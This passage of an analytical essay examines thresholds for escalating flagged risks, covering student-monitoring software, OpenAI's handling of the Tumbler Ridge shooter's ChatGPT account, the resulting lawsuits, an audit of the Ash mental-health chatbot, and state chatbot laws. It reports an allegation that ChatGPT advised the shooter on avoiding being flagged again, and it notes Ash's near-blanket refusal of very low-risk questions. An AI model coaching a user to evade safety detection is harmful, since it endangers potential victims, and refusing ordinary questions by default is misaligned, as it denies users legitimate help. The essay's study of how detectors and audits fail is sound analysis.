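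Schools can also treat students unequally after the software flags them. In a 2024 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, 55% of LGBTQ+ students said they or someone they knew had got into trouble over flagged activity, compared with 41% of other students. Among students with a formal plan for a disability, 33% had got into trouble for how they responded to staff about a flag, compared with 27% of students without such a plan. The first comparison is hard to interpret because many classmates may know about the same incident, and LGBTQ+ students probably know more LGBTQ+ students. The second is more direct, but the gap is small.

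None of this gives a false-alarm rate for each group. A district could calculate these rates from its own alerts if staff recorded their verdicts the same way for every student. The rates still wouldn't reveal bias in the verdicts. For example, a principal who is quicker to see a threat in a Black student's joke would record fewer false alarms for Black students.

### Students whom an alert helped

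Tracy Clements, a school counsellor in Neosho, Missouri, had little interest in the Beacon software when the district first offered it. She told The Pitch that within weeks it flagged a student who was searching for a way to die. She could not reach the parents, so she drove to the house, found signs that the student was preparing an attempt, and arranged help.

The New York Times' *Spying on Student Devices, Schools Aim to Intercept Self-Harm Before It Happens* describes another Neosho case, in which a 16-year-old texted a friend while her family slept, saying she planned to harm herself. The alert went to the head counsellor, who sent it to the police. An officer woke her mother, and they found that the girl had already begun an attempt and rushed her to hospital.

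These cases are anecdotes, but they still deserve some weight. In the second, the attempt had started, nobody in the house knew of the danger, and help arrived within hours at most. Clements also thinks the software finds students with good grades and social skills who hide their distress from adults but are "more honest with Google". This is an advantage over REACH VET, which often flagged veterans whom staff already knew.

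Many Vancouver staff also value the less urgent alerts. One counsellor told Bryan and Lurye that an alert lets her meet a student she might not otherwise have met. A false alarm that leads to a friendly conversation could have almost no downside, or might even benefit the student.

### Claims about lives saved

The companies' statistics are much less convincing than the individual cases. Gaggle referred Budington to a survey in which users of student safety platforms estimated that the software had helped prevent a median of one suicide per 200 students over two years. That is 0.25% of students a year, 25 times the general population's suicide rate of about 0.01%. The respondents were presumably counting students who had mentioned suicide and received help, most of whom would have survived anyway.

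GoGuardian credits Beacon with ending student suicides in Neosho, where the number fell from an average of two a year to none in four years. If the underlying rate had been two a year, the chance of four years without a suicide would be about 1 in 3,000. But districts tend to buy such software after an unusually bad period, and a company can choose its best result from many customers. Neosho had also spent years building a community mental health programme, and Clements gives that work part of the credit.

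*A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* compares youth suicide rates in 65 counties with sustained Beacon use to those in 1,236 other counties. The rates were similar before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 they were 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties. GoGuardian describes the analysis as its own. The counties were not randomly assigned, so districts that bought Beacon and kept it may also have hired more counsellors or differed in other ways.

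The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Suppose Beacon monitored half of the young people in a county and flagged half of those it monitored who would otherwise have died. Even if each flag prevented a death, the suicide rate would fall by only 25%. A real reduction of 26.4% would require wide coverage, few missed cases and an almost perfect response.

The RAND researchers found no study that had followed flagged students to see who was really at risk, or looked for at-risk students the software missed. Without a count of missed cases, nobody can calculate the software's sensitivity, and without a fair comparison group, nobody can estimate how much harm the alerts prevent. Some districts do not track the software's effectiveness, including Owasso, where officials told Bryan and Lurye that they believe Gaggle has saved lives. In the same school year that Owasso received 168 alerts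 for harassment, a nonbinary student there died by suicide after relentless bullying. A federal investigation found that the district had shown "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment. Better detection would do little for students if their school does not act on the reports it already has.

A trial could test the larger claims. A group the size of Gaggle's 6 million students would have about 600 suicides a year at the general population's rate. If districts adopted the software in random order, so that half of the students had it for a year before the rest, a 26% reduction would mean nearly 80 fewer deaths in the monitored half. That is more than three times the variation expected from chance. A 10% reduction would mean about 30 fewer deaths and could easily go unnoticed. Suicide is rarer among younger children, so a trial would probably need more than a year.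 Meanwhile, districts could follow RAND's advice, summarised by District Administration, to record false positives, disciplinary action and police involvement after each alert.

### A counsellor's talk or an officer at the door

The New York Times contrasts the 16-year-old in Neosho with a 17-year-old in Connecticut. Her parents missed a call to their landline around midnight, and fifteen minutes later three police officers were at the door because monitoring software had flagged the girl as at urgent risk. Within a few minutes, the officers established that the words came from a poem she had written years earlier. Her mother called the visit "one of the worst experiences of her life".

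If a counsellor had asked about the poem at school the next day, the same mistake would have led only to an awkward conversation. Under the cost rule, if H is again 100 times the cost of a talk and a talk averts a fifth of the harm, a talk is justified when the probability of danger is above 5%. If a police visit costs as much as 30 talks and averts three-fifths of the harm, its threshold is 50% when the only alternative is to do nothing. When a counsellor is available, choosing the visit instead adds the cost of 29 talks and, in a dangerous case, averts additional harm equal to the cost of 40 talks, so the visit is the better choice only above about 73%. An alert with a one-in-three chance of being right would therefore justify a talk but not a visit.

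At night, waiting until morning to talk to the student may be too late, so a police visit can be justified at a lower probability of danger. But a school that sends every night-time alert to the police is choosing its most intrusive hand-off because of the hour, regardless of the evidence of danger. In Neosho, a counsellor read the alert before involving the police, and the message described a plan to act. In Connecticut, another call to the parents might have settled the matter. Ten of the 14 companies that O'Daffer and colleagues examined already have staff on call after hours to support schools. Schools could have those staff, or a counsellor shared between districts, keep trying to reach the family for a few minutes before asking for an officer, unless the message suggests that an attempt has already begun.

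## Tumbler Ridge and the threshold for telling the police

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two members of her family at home, then five students and an educational assistant at her former school, and then herself. OpenAI staff had read some of her ChatGPT conversations in June 2025 and decided not to tell the police. OpenAI has since loosened the rule behind that decision, and dozens of plaintiffs are suing the company in a US court.

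### What OpenAI says it did

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version in a letter to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the shooting. An automated system detected the account. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's policies and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer her because, from what it could see at the time, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

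OpenAI approached the police after the attack, according to The Associated Press (2026). O'Leary wrote that once the shooter's name was public, the company discovered she had used a second account and gave the police that one too. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised in a local newspaper for not having alerted the police to the first account.

### What reporters and plaintiffs allege

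OpenAI has confirmed that staff considered referring the case to the police, and The Wall Street Journal reported that they disagreed about it. According to The Next Web's (2026) summary of that reporting, about a dozen employees read the conversations, and some saw an imminent risk of serious harm and wanted to tell the Canadian police, but the company's leaders applied a "higher threshold". The plaintiffs say that two of the employees who reviewed the account recommended contacting the authorities.

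The victims' families also allege that OpenAI's leaders stayed silent because a report would have exposed how many violent conversations take place on ChatGPT, according to Reuters' *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* (2026). No court has tested this allegation.

Mark Follman investigated the second account for Mother Jones, and *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) describes his investigation. Follman reports that ChatGPT advised the shooter on how to avoid being flagged again. He asked OpenAI whether its systems ever flagged the second account and got no answer.

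OpenAI replies that the plaintiffs quote the conversations selectively. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that, by the company's own count, ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. If these counts are right, ChatGPT made the gentlest kind of hand-off, a recommendation to seek help, hundreds of times without preventing the attack. A long run of refusals is also a warning sign, and a company could use one to trigger a human review.

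### Detected, read and not referred

The detector worked on the first account and the conversations reached people who could have acted, so a perfect detector would have led to the same decision. The failure came at the next threshold, between banning a user and telling the police. The second account may have been a different kind of failure, since nobody outside OpenAI knows whether any human saw it before the attack.

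O'Leary didn't define "credible" or "imminent", but in ordinary usage the two words exclude different people. Requiring a threat to be credible excludes users who are unlikely to act, such as a novelist, a teenager showing off, or someone whose fury at an employer will pass within days. The requirement works like a minimum value of p, the probability of danger.

Requiring a threat to be imminent excludes people who may well act, but not soon. The attack came about eight months after OpenAI reviewed the account. Even a reviewer who foresaw the attack and its date could have concluded in June 2025 that it was not imminent.

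There are sensible reasons to require that a threat be imminent before telling the police. People abandon many violent plans, and a distant danger leaves time for something gentler than a police visit. But waiting makes sense only if somebody keeps watching. A therapist who decides that a patient's threat is not imminent will usually see the patient again next week. OpenAI banned the user, so it could no longer monitor that account. It then relied on its systems to recognise her if she came back, but they failed to do so when she did.

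### How the criteria changed

OpenAI has described its test in three slightly different ways.

| Source | What OpenAI looks for | What it then does |
|---|---|---|
| O'Leary, on the June 2025 decision | Credible and imminent planning | Refers the user to the police |
| OpenAI post available in February 2026 | An imminent threat of serious physical harm to others | "May" refer the user |
| OpenAI policy, April 2026 | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Notifies the police |

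The middle row's wording comes from CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*, and the last row's comes from OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

The most important change is that the criteria now focus on risk rather than planning. O'Leary explained that they allow for users who never discuss the target, means and timing of an attack but may still be about to commit one. Mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. She wrote that under the new protocol, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today.

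OpenAI's test still includes the word "imminent", so the company must now be willing to infer imminence from weaker evidence. It calls this flexibility, but in terms of the cost rule it has lowered the threshold.

O'Leary dated the work with outside experts to "several months ago", so the revision began before the shooting. She did not say whether anyone applied the looser criteria to accounts that OpenAI had already reviewed and banned. A company that lowers its threshold can recheck the cases it narrowly decided not to refer under the old one, and there should be far fewer of those than new flags. If OpenAI had finished the revision and done this before February, it might have referred the account in time.

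O'Leary also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems. By April the process had an extra stage. Trained reviewers read each flagged conversation in context. If it suggests serious real-world harm, it goes to a more detailed investigation with structured criteria before anyone decides whether to refer it to the police.

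### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. That is about two a day, or one for every five million weekly users. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no breakdown by outcome or place and no figure for any earlier quarter. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the looser criteria led to more referrals.

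An outsider can learn little about accuracy from the number of referrals either. A system that finds 150 of 200 dangerous users and wrongly reports 50 others makes 200 referrals. So does one that finds 10 of 1,000 and wrongly reports 190. The first system has a PPV of 75% and a sensitivity of 75%, while the second has a PPV of 5% and a sensitivity of 1%. To tell the two systems apart, an outsider would need to know how many conversations the reviewers read, what the police found after each referral, and how many violent users OpenAI never reported.

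Outcomes can be ambiguous even when OpenAI presents them as successes. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, followed up the two news reports that OpenAI linked to as evidence that referrals disrupt violent plots. One concerned a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian government. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. The referral may have prevented a killing or been a false alarm. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the investigators lacked context that OpenAI's reviewers had.

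OpenAI publishes exact figures for some other contacts with the authorities. For the first half of 2026, its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation to a US clearing house. It also lists 28 emergency requests for data from governments, which are not referrals by OpenAI. The company has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, but has not committed to including outcomes or error rates.

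Comparable figures from other AI companies would help show whether 200 is high or low, but policies alone, such as those Cheon and colleagues read, would not.

### From a therapist's duty to a company's

The plaintiffs' main legal argument comes from a murder in 1969. Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a woman, and the psychologist could tell that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

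Her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's supreme court held that therapists have a duty to protect other people from dangerous patients. As Lawfare summarises it, the duty begins once a therapist knows, or should have known, that a patient is likely to be seriously violent towards someone the therapist could reasonably identify. The therapist must then take reasonable care to protect that person, which can require more than a warning.

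British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) lists eight claims. The first applies *Tarasoff* to an AI company and alleges that OpenAI negligently failed to warn the police. Others accuse OpenAI of giving ChatGPT back to a user it had removed, of aiding a mass shooting, and of publicly undertaking to detect threats and then doing so carelessly. The province wants to recover public costs such as policing, health care and a new school. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), the province also wants a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, so a judge could end up helping to set the threshold.

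*OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports both sides' arguments about whether the duty extends this far. Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, argues that ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including the shooter, and that OpenAI's reviewers had recognised the danger. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law. It also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. This free-speech argument seems more relevant to what ChatGPT wrote to the shooter than to what OpenAI failed to tell the police.

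The requirement of an identifiable victim may be a bigger problem for the plaintiffs. OpenAI's filing describes the therapist's duty as covering threats against "a readily identifiable person", and the public record doesn't establish that the June 2025 conversations identified one. OpenAI's current criteria go further than *Tarasoff*, because they can lead to a referral even when the user has named no target. The precedent better fits a separate case, reported in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, in which a woman alleges that OpenAI knew her stalker was dangerous and failed to warn the people named in his chats.

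Causation is also in dispute. The plaintiffs have to show that a warning would probably have prevented the attack, which is close to estimating e, the share of harm that a hand-off averts. The Canadian lawyer who writes as kylaleelawyer notes that no Canadian court has decided whether a technology company owes such a duty.

OpenAI has argued since September that the cases belong in British Columbia. The families want to keep them in California, partly because British Columbia's law limits what they can recover for a death. On 18 November OpenAI asked the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, to dismiss all 41 lawsuits. On 3 December she refused to keep the quoted conversations secret, apart from narrow redactions. The parties are still arguing over the complete logs. As of 8 December she had not ruled on whether OpenAI had a duty to warn.

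Her answer will affect companies' incentives as well as compensation. A company that nobody can sue over a missed case bears little of the harm H, so it has a reason to set its threshold too high. A company that faces lawsuits over missed cases but not over false alarms has a reason to set it too low, and may refer people to protect itself. The claim about a careless undertaking could have a worse side effect. If OpenAI is liable because it promised to look for threats and did it badly, another company might decide it is safer not to look.

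### What one missed case can show

The right decision in June 2025 is less obvious than it seems after the attack. Under any rule that would have led OpenAI to refer this user to the police, it would also have had to refer everyone whose conversations looked at least as alarming, and it has not said how many such people there were.

Suppose that referring a future attacker to the police has a 10% chance of preventing an attack that would kill eight people, so each such referral saves 0.8 lives on average. Suppose also that one in 10,000 police contacts with harmless users ends in a death. Both figures are guesses, but they illustrate that whether referrals save lives overall depends heavily on how many harmless users have similar accounts.

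| Similar accounts per attacker | PPV | Deaths prevented | Deaths caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.8 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.8 | 10 |

With 1,000 similar accounts, referring everyone saves lives on balance, even though 999 of the 1,000 referrals are false alarms. With more than about 8,000, referring everyone loses more lives than it saves. The table leaves out wrongful arrests and the users who would stop confiding in ChatGPT, so the real break-even point would be lower. We can't tell from the shooting which row is closest to the truth, because every row contains one attacker.

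The families' allegation about motive complicates their case. If ChatGPT really hosts an embarrassing number of violent conversations, many accounts are probably like this one, and a low threshold would mean reporting many harmless people to the police.

The reported disagreement among staff is better evidence than the attack itself because it came before the attack. But how often reviewers recommended a referral, were overruled, and turned out to be wrong also matters. OpenAI could count those cases from its records and ask the police what became of the users. It could also test for hindsight bias by having independent reviewers read the June 2025 conversations mixed in with 100 similar sets, without knowing which user became a killer, and checking whether they pick hers out.

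### Whether to lower the threshold

The best argument for a lower threshold is that the police may know things that a chatbot company doesn't. CP24 reports that the authorities had dealt with the shooter several times before the attack and had apprehended her under the Mental Health Act more than once. To OpenAI she was one of many users who wrote about violence. A police officer could have read her conversations with that history in mind.

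The police also do not have to visit everyone who is referred to them. Suppose they check their records first, and that half of future attackers have a worrying history, compared with 2.5% of other users who write similar things. In the table's third row, the police would then contact about 250 people instead of 10,000. Expected deaths from those contacts would fall from 1 to 0.025, while the deaths prevented would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, so the rule would now prevent more deaths than it caused.

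This filter has its own drawbacks, since nearly all the visits would go to people who had already been in trouble or in psychiatric care, and police would learn private things about thousands of others. The shooter's history also raises doubts about e, because the authorities knew the shooter and had intervened before, and the attack still happened. The conversations might have given them information they lacked, or another report might have changed nothing.

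The main argument against referring more conversations to the police is volume. If OpenAI made 100 times as many referrals, police forces around the world would receive over 200 a day from one company, and officers who found most of them baseless would probably take the next one less seriously. A mistaken referral can also do lasting damage, as the arrest of the 13-year-old in Tennessee showed.

The present evidence supports dropping the imminence test when OpenAI bans someone more strongly than it supports a much lower threshold everywhere. After a ban for violence, the company can no longer see whether a credible threat is becoming imminent. If its reviewers find the threat credible, either they should pass it to someone who can keep watching or OpenAI should keep the account open under close review, with strict limits on what ChatGPT will answer.

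OpenAI's newest measures may create more of these moments. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Either step could drive a user away, and neither brings in a human. According to OpenAI's court filing, the shooter complained about ChatGPT's safer replies and said she would use another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

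## Auditing hand-offs in real conversations

A company can count its false alarms by reading the conversations its system flagged, but its missed cases are among the conversations that nobody read. In the example of 1,000,000 conversations, careful reviewers could sort the 10,890 flagged ones into true and false alarms. The 100 missed cases are scattered among the other 989,110, about one in every 9,900. Reading all of those at ten minutes each would take almost 165,000 hours.

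Lawsuits and news reports reveal a few missed cases, as they did after Tumbler Ridge, but mostly the ones that ended worst. A second detector can search the unflagged conversations with little effort, but it finds only the misses it can recognise. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) combined a second detector with a random sample to audit Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI.

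### How the Ash audit worked

Ash's chatbot can include crisis resources, such as the 988 number, in its reply. Separately, a safety classifier monitors the user's messages and displays a banner with crisis resources if it confirms a risk. The classifier has no access to the chatbot's replies, so each can catch cases the other misses. The audit counted a failure only when a user at risk received crisis resources from neither.

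Stamatis and colleagues randomly sampled 10,000 sessions each from September and December 2025, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. A language model judge assessed every session four times for suicidal thoughts or self-injury without intent to die. Two psychologists reviewed each session that the judge flagged but the classifier had not, and a third settled any disagreement.

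| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | |
| Sessions the judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Classifier had caught them too (no review) | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Psychologists confirmed a risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Chatbot had given crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |
| User had received nothing | 3 | 0 | 3 |

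The classifier missed 80 confirmed cases, and the chatbot dealt with 77 of them. One user had explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier missed the message, but the chatbot decoded it and offered crisis resources.

All three failures involved self-injury rather than suicidal thoughts. In one, the user made an ambiguous reference to "SH" at the end of the session. In another, the chatbot got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no hotline. In the third, it calmed a user who wanted to self-harm, and the user wrote afterwards that the urge had gone away.

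The researchers required more judge flags in December because September's rule had produced more sessions than the psychologists could keep reviewing. Ash had no failures in December's 35 cases, but this is only weak evidence that it had improved. If it had still been failing in 3 of every 45 such cases, it would have had about a 9% chance of handling all 35 without a failure.

### Three failures out of how many?

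The three failures can be divided by 800, 80 or 20,000, and the results differ 250-fold.

| Calculation | Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 3/800 | 0.38% | Known failures among sessions the judge flagged |
| 3/80 | 3.75% | How often the chatbot failed in confirmed cases that the classifier had missed |
| 3/20,000 | 0.015% | Known failures among all sampled sessions |

Stamatis and colleagues give most prominence to 3/800, the least useful of the three figures. Its denominator includes 264 sessions in which psychologists found no risk, so a judge that raises more false alarms makes Ash look safer. If the researchers had applied December's stricter rule to both months, the judge would have flagged 482 sessions instead of 800. The three failures would still have counted, because the judge flagged each of them in at least three of its four runs, and the rate would have been 0.62%.

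The 3/80 figure is a good measure of the chatbot as a backup for the classifier, though with so few failures the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 10.6%. It overstates how often the whole system fails, because it leaves out the dangerous sessions that the classifier caught. Nobody reviewed those 456 sessions, so among the dangerous sessions that the judge found, the failure rate was between 0.56% (3 of 536), if all 456 were dangerous, and 3.75% (3 of 80), if none were. The researchers define their primary measure as the share of confirmed cases in which the user received nothing, which corresponds much more closely to this range than to 3/800.

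Dividing by 20,000 helps a company estimate how many failures to expect. At this rate, a service with 100 million similar sessions would have at least 15,000. But the rate is a poor measure of the quality of the hand-offs, because it would fall if more users came to Ash to talk about exam stress. It also counts as a success every session that the judge did not flag.

### What 600 random sessions can establish

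Stamatis and colleagues checked the judge by giving clinicians a random sample of 600 of the 20,000 sessions, without showing them the judge's or classifier's results. The clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six sessions. The judge had flagged all six, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in each. The judge had also flagged five of the other 594 sessions.

The judge's sensitivity was therefore 100%, but with only six dangerous sessions, the 95% confidence interval runs from 54.1% to 100%. A judge that misses almost half of dangerous sessions could still catch all six by chance.

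The sample also provides a rough check on the classifier. If 1% of sessions were dangerous, the 20,000 included about 200 dangerous ones, and the classifier missed at least 80 of them, or 40%. With only six cases in the sample, the real share could easily be half or double that. On this evidence, Ash depends heavily on the chatbot to notice danger, and a company with only the classifier would miss many cases.

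When an audit finds no failures at all, statisticians use the rule of three to work out how high the failure rate could still be. If the true rate is m, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. The upper limit, with 95% confidence, is the value of m that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An auditor who checks 300 cases and finds no failures can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For small n, the full equation is more accurate, and with six cases it gives an upper limit of 39%. The published interval has a slightly higher upper limit for the miss rate, 45.9%, because it is two-sided and leaves 2.5% at each end.

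The result depends on what n counts. Stamatis and colleagues set n to 600 and report that the rate of missed cases is below 0.5%. That is the rate among all conversations. Only 1% of the sampled sessions were dangerous, so a rate of 0.5% would mean that Ash was missing half of them. To put an upper limit on the share of dangerous cases that a system misses, n has to be the number of dangerous cases, which was six.

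This matters even more for a general chatbot. If 0.1% of its conversations are dangerous, a random sample of 600 has a 55% chance of containing none. In that case, a service with no detector and no helpline would pass the audit with no missed cases and the same upper limit of 0.5%.

The researchers also estimate how many failures the judge may have missed. They divide the three known failures by the judge's lowest plausible sensitivity, 54.1%, which gives about 5.5 failures among the 20,000 sessions. This assumes that the chatbot handles the sessions the judge overlooks as well as it handles the others. But the judge and the chatbot are both language models, and a message too vague for one to recognize as dangerous may well be too vague for the other. If the judge overlooked 20 of 200 dangerous sessions and the chatbot failed in half of those, there would be 13 failures, including the three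 known ones, and a random sample of 600 sessions would probably contain none of them.

### How many conversations an auditor has to read

Suppose an auditor wants to show that a system misses fewer than 5% of dangerous cases. With no misses, 59 cases are enough, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. With one miss, the auditor needs 93. The table shows how many dangerous cases an auditor must check without finding a miss, and about how many random conversations would contain that many.

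| Miss rate to rule out | Dangerous cases, no misses | Conversations at a 1% base rate | Conversations at a 0.1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 20% | 14 | 1,400 | 14,000 |
| 10% | 29 | 2,900 | 29,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 5,900 | 59,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 29,900 | 299,000 |

Reading 59,000 conversations at ten minutes each would take about 9,800 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work for one person. A company with hundreds of millions of users can afford that. A small start-up might not have that many conversations.

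The auditor's false alarms are another problem. If an auditor wrongly judges one safe conversation in 200 to be dangerous, 59,000 conversations will produce about 295 false cases alongside the 59 real ones. The system will have correctly ignored most of the false cases, so they will look like misses. Clinicians often disagreed about simulated users, so each apparent case needs at least one more independent auditor.

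### Reading more just below the threshold

An auditor can find more misses for the same effort by reading more of the conversations that came close to being flagged. In this method, called stratified sampling, the auditor divides the unflagged conversations into bands by detector score, reads a different share of each band, and reweights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

Suppose the 10,000 highest-scoring of the 989,110 unflagged conversations contain 60 of the 100 missed cases. The auditor reads 2,000 of those 10,000 conversations and 10,000 of the other 979,110.

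| | Just below the threshold | All other unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 979,110 |
| Missed cases | 60 | 40 |
| Conversations read | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Missed cases the auditor expects to find | 12 | 0.4 |
| Weight of each case found | 5 | 98 |

A purely random sample of 12,000 unflagged conversations would contain only about one missed case. The stratified sample contains about 12, nearly all from the upper band. The auditor read one in five conversations in that band, so each case found there represents five, and 12 cases represent 60. Without this weighting, the auditor would estimate about 990 missed cases from 12 in 12,000 conversations, ten times the true number.

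The lower band causes most of the uncertainty. The auditor will probably find no missed cases there, but by the rule of three there could still be up to 294. The detector's sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 94%, if there are none, to 72%, if there are 294. The true figure in this example is 90%. Users who hide their intentions are likely to have low scores, so a company that reads only the upper band to save money would be likely to miss them.

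The upper band is still the most useful for choosing a threshold. In this example, 0.6% of its conversations are dangerous. If a hand-off is worthwhile above a probability of 0.1%, as might be true of giving a helpline number, the service should extend it to this band. If a hand-off is worthwhile only above 5%, the service should keep its current threshold, even though it now knows about 60 missed cases.

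September's looser rule let Stamatis and colleagues examine a band of this kind. The judge had flagged 318 sessions in only one or two runs, too few to count under December's rule. None was a failure, and they put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.94%, again per session. The psychologists received only 276 sessions from that month, including the three failures, so they cannot have reviewed at least 45 of the 318. The classifier had already detected a risk in the sessions they did not receive. The result suggests that the stricter rule missed few failures, but nobody can calculate a miss rate from it without knowing how many of the 318 sessions were dangerous.

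### What the Ash audit leaves open

Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and the company partly funded the research of a fifth. They still count all three cases as failures, including the one in which the user said the conversation had helped. But the transcripts are private, for good reason, so outsiders cannot check these judgments. The users had also volunteered their data. People who are afraid of being reported seem less likely to volunteer, and they may be more guarded about what they write.

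The blinding was incomplete. The clinicians had to decide both whether a session contained a risk and whether the chatbot had given crisis resources, so they presumably read its replies. A crisis number in a reply strongly suggests that the user was in danger, and a relaxed reply suggests the opposite. It would be better for clinicians to judge the user's messages before seeing any replies.

The audit was designed to find misses and provides little information about Ash's false alarms. The psychologists did not review the sessions the classifier had flagged, so the share of its banners that went to people at no risk is unknown. A benchmark in the same paper gives some reason for concern. Ash's chatbot, tested without the classifier, directly answered very low-risk questions, such as which US state has the highest suicide rate, only about 5% of the time. Three versions of GPT-5 always answered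 them. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that Ash's low rate could reflect either careful judgement or indiscriminate avoidance.

Another limit of an audit like this one is that it measures whether a hand-off happened, not how much harm it averted. It shows that 77 people whom the classifier missed were given crisis resources, but not whether any of them called a helpline or were safer the next day. The user whose urge to self-harm passed counts as a failure, while someone who received a number and closed the app counts as a success. Stamatis and colleagues themselves warn against judging safety only by whether a reply contains hotline text.

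### What the chatbot laws require

Several US states now require chatbot companies to make hand-offs, and some also require them to publish figures. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. Gluck (2026) writes in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* that definitions like this may also cover general-purpose assistants. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with such laws by mid-2026, all of which require companies to direct users to crisis resources.

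| Law | What triggers a referral | Figures the company must publish or report |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | The user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm | Number of referrals, to the state each year from 1 July 2027 |
| New York, in force since November 2025 | The user expresses suicidal ideation or self-harm | None |
| Oregon SB 1546, from January 2027 | The user expresses ideation or intent, for suicide or self-harm | Number of referrals, online by 31 December each year |
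| Washington HB 2225, from January 2027 | The user expresses suicidal ideation or self-harm, including eating disorders | Number of referrals in the previous year, online |

California, Oregon and Washington also make companies publish their protocols. Connecticut and Rhode Island extend the duty to users who express an intention to harm others, according to MultiState.

All four laws in the table are triggered by something the user expresses, and none gives a probability of danger. That is reasonable for a helpline number, but the wording leaves companies a lot of discretion. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires "reasonable efforts" to detect such expressions, but Mondaq points out that the law doesn't define "reasonable" or "expression". California requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation, but Daily Journal notes that the law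 gives no guidance on which methods qualify. None of the four laws sets a maximum miss rate.

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) goes further, requiring companies to use clinical expertise to decide how the chatbot will intervene if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a crisis line number. This addresses a problem Nepal and colleagues found, in which chatbots stopped recommending outside help after one refusal. Gluck notes that the law does not define the additional intervention, so it might not involve a human.

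The first figures may also be late or confusing. California's first reports should cover 2026. Oregon's first report is due by the end of 2027 but must cover the preceding calendar year, when the law was not yet in force. According to Mondaq, companies in Washington may also not know whether to count referrals from before that state's law takes effect.

### Why a count of referrals reveals so little

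Suppose three services each handle 1,000,000 conversations and each report 10,890 referrals.

| | Service A | Service B | Service C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous conversations | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| True alarms | 900 | 100 | 9,000 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 10,790 | 1,890 |
| Missed cases | 100 | 900 | 11,000 |
| PPV | 8% | 0.9% | 83% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 10% | 45% |

Their official reports would contain the same number, which would be as uninformative as OpenAI's count of police referrals. A drop from one year to the next could mean that fewer users were in danger, that the detector had become more precise, or that it had stopped working.

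The laws also count referrals rather than people. If each recommendation counted as a referral, the most persistent chatbot that Nepal and colleagues tested could produce about ten times as many referrals as the least persistent one with the same group of users.

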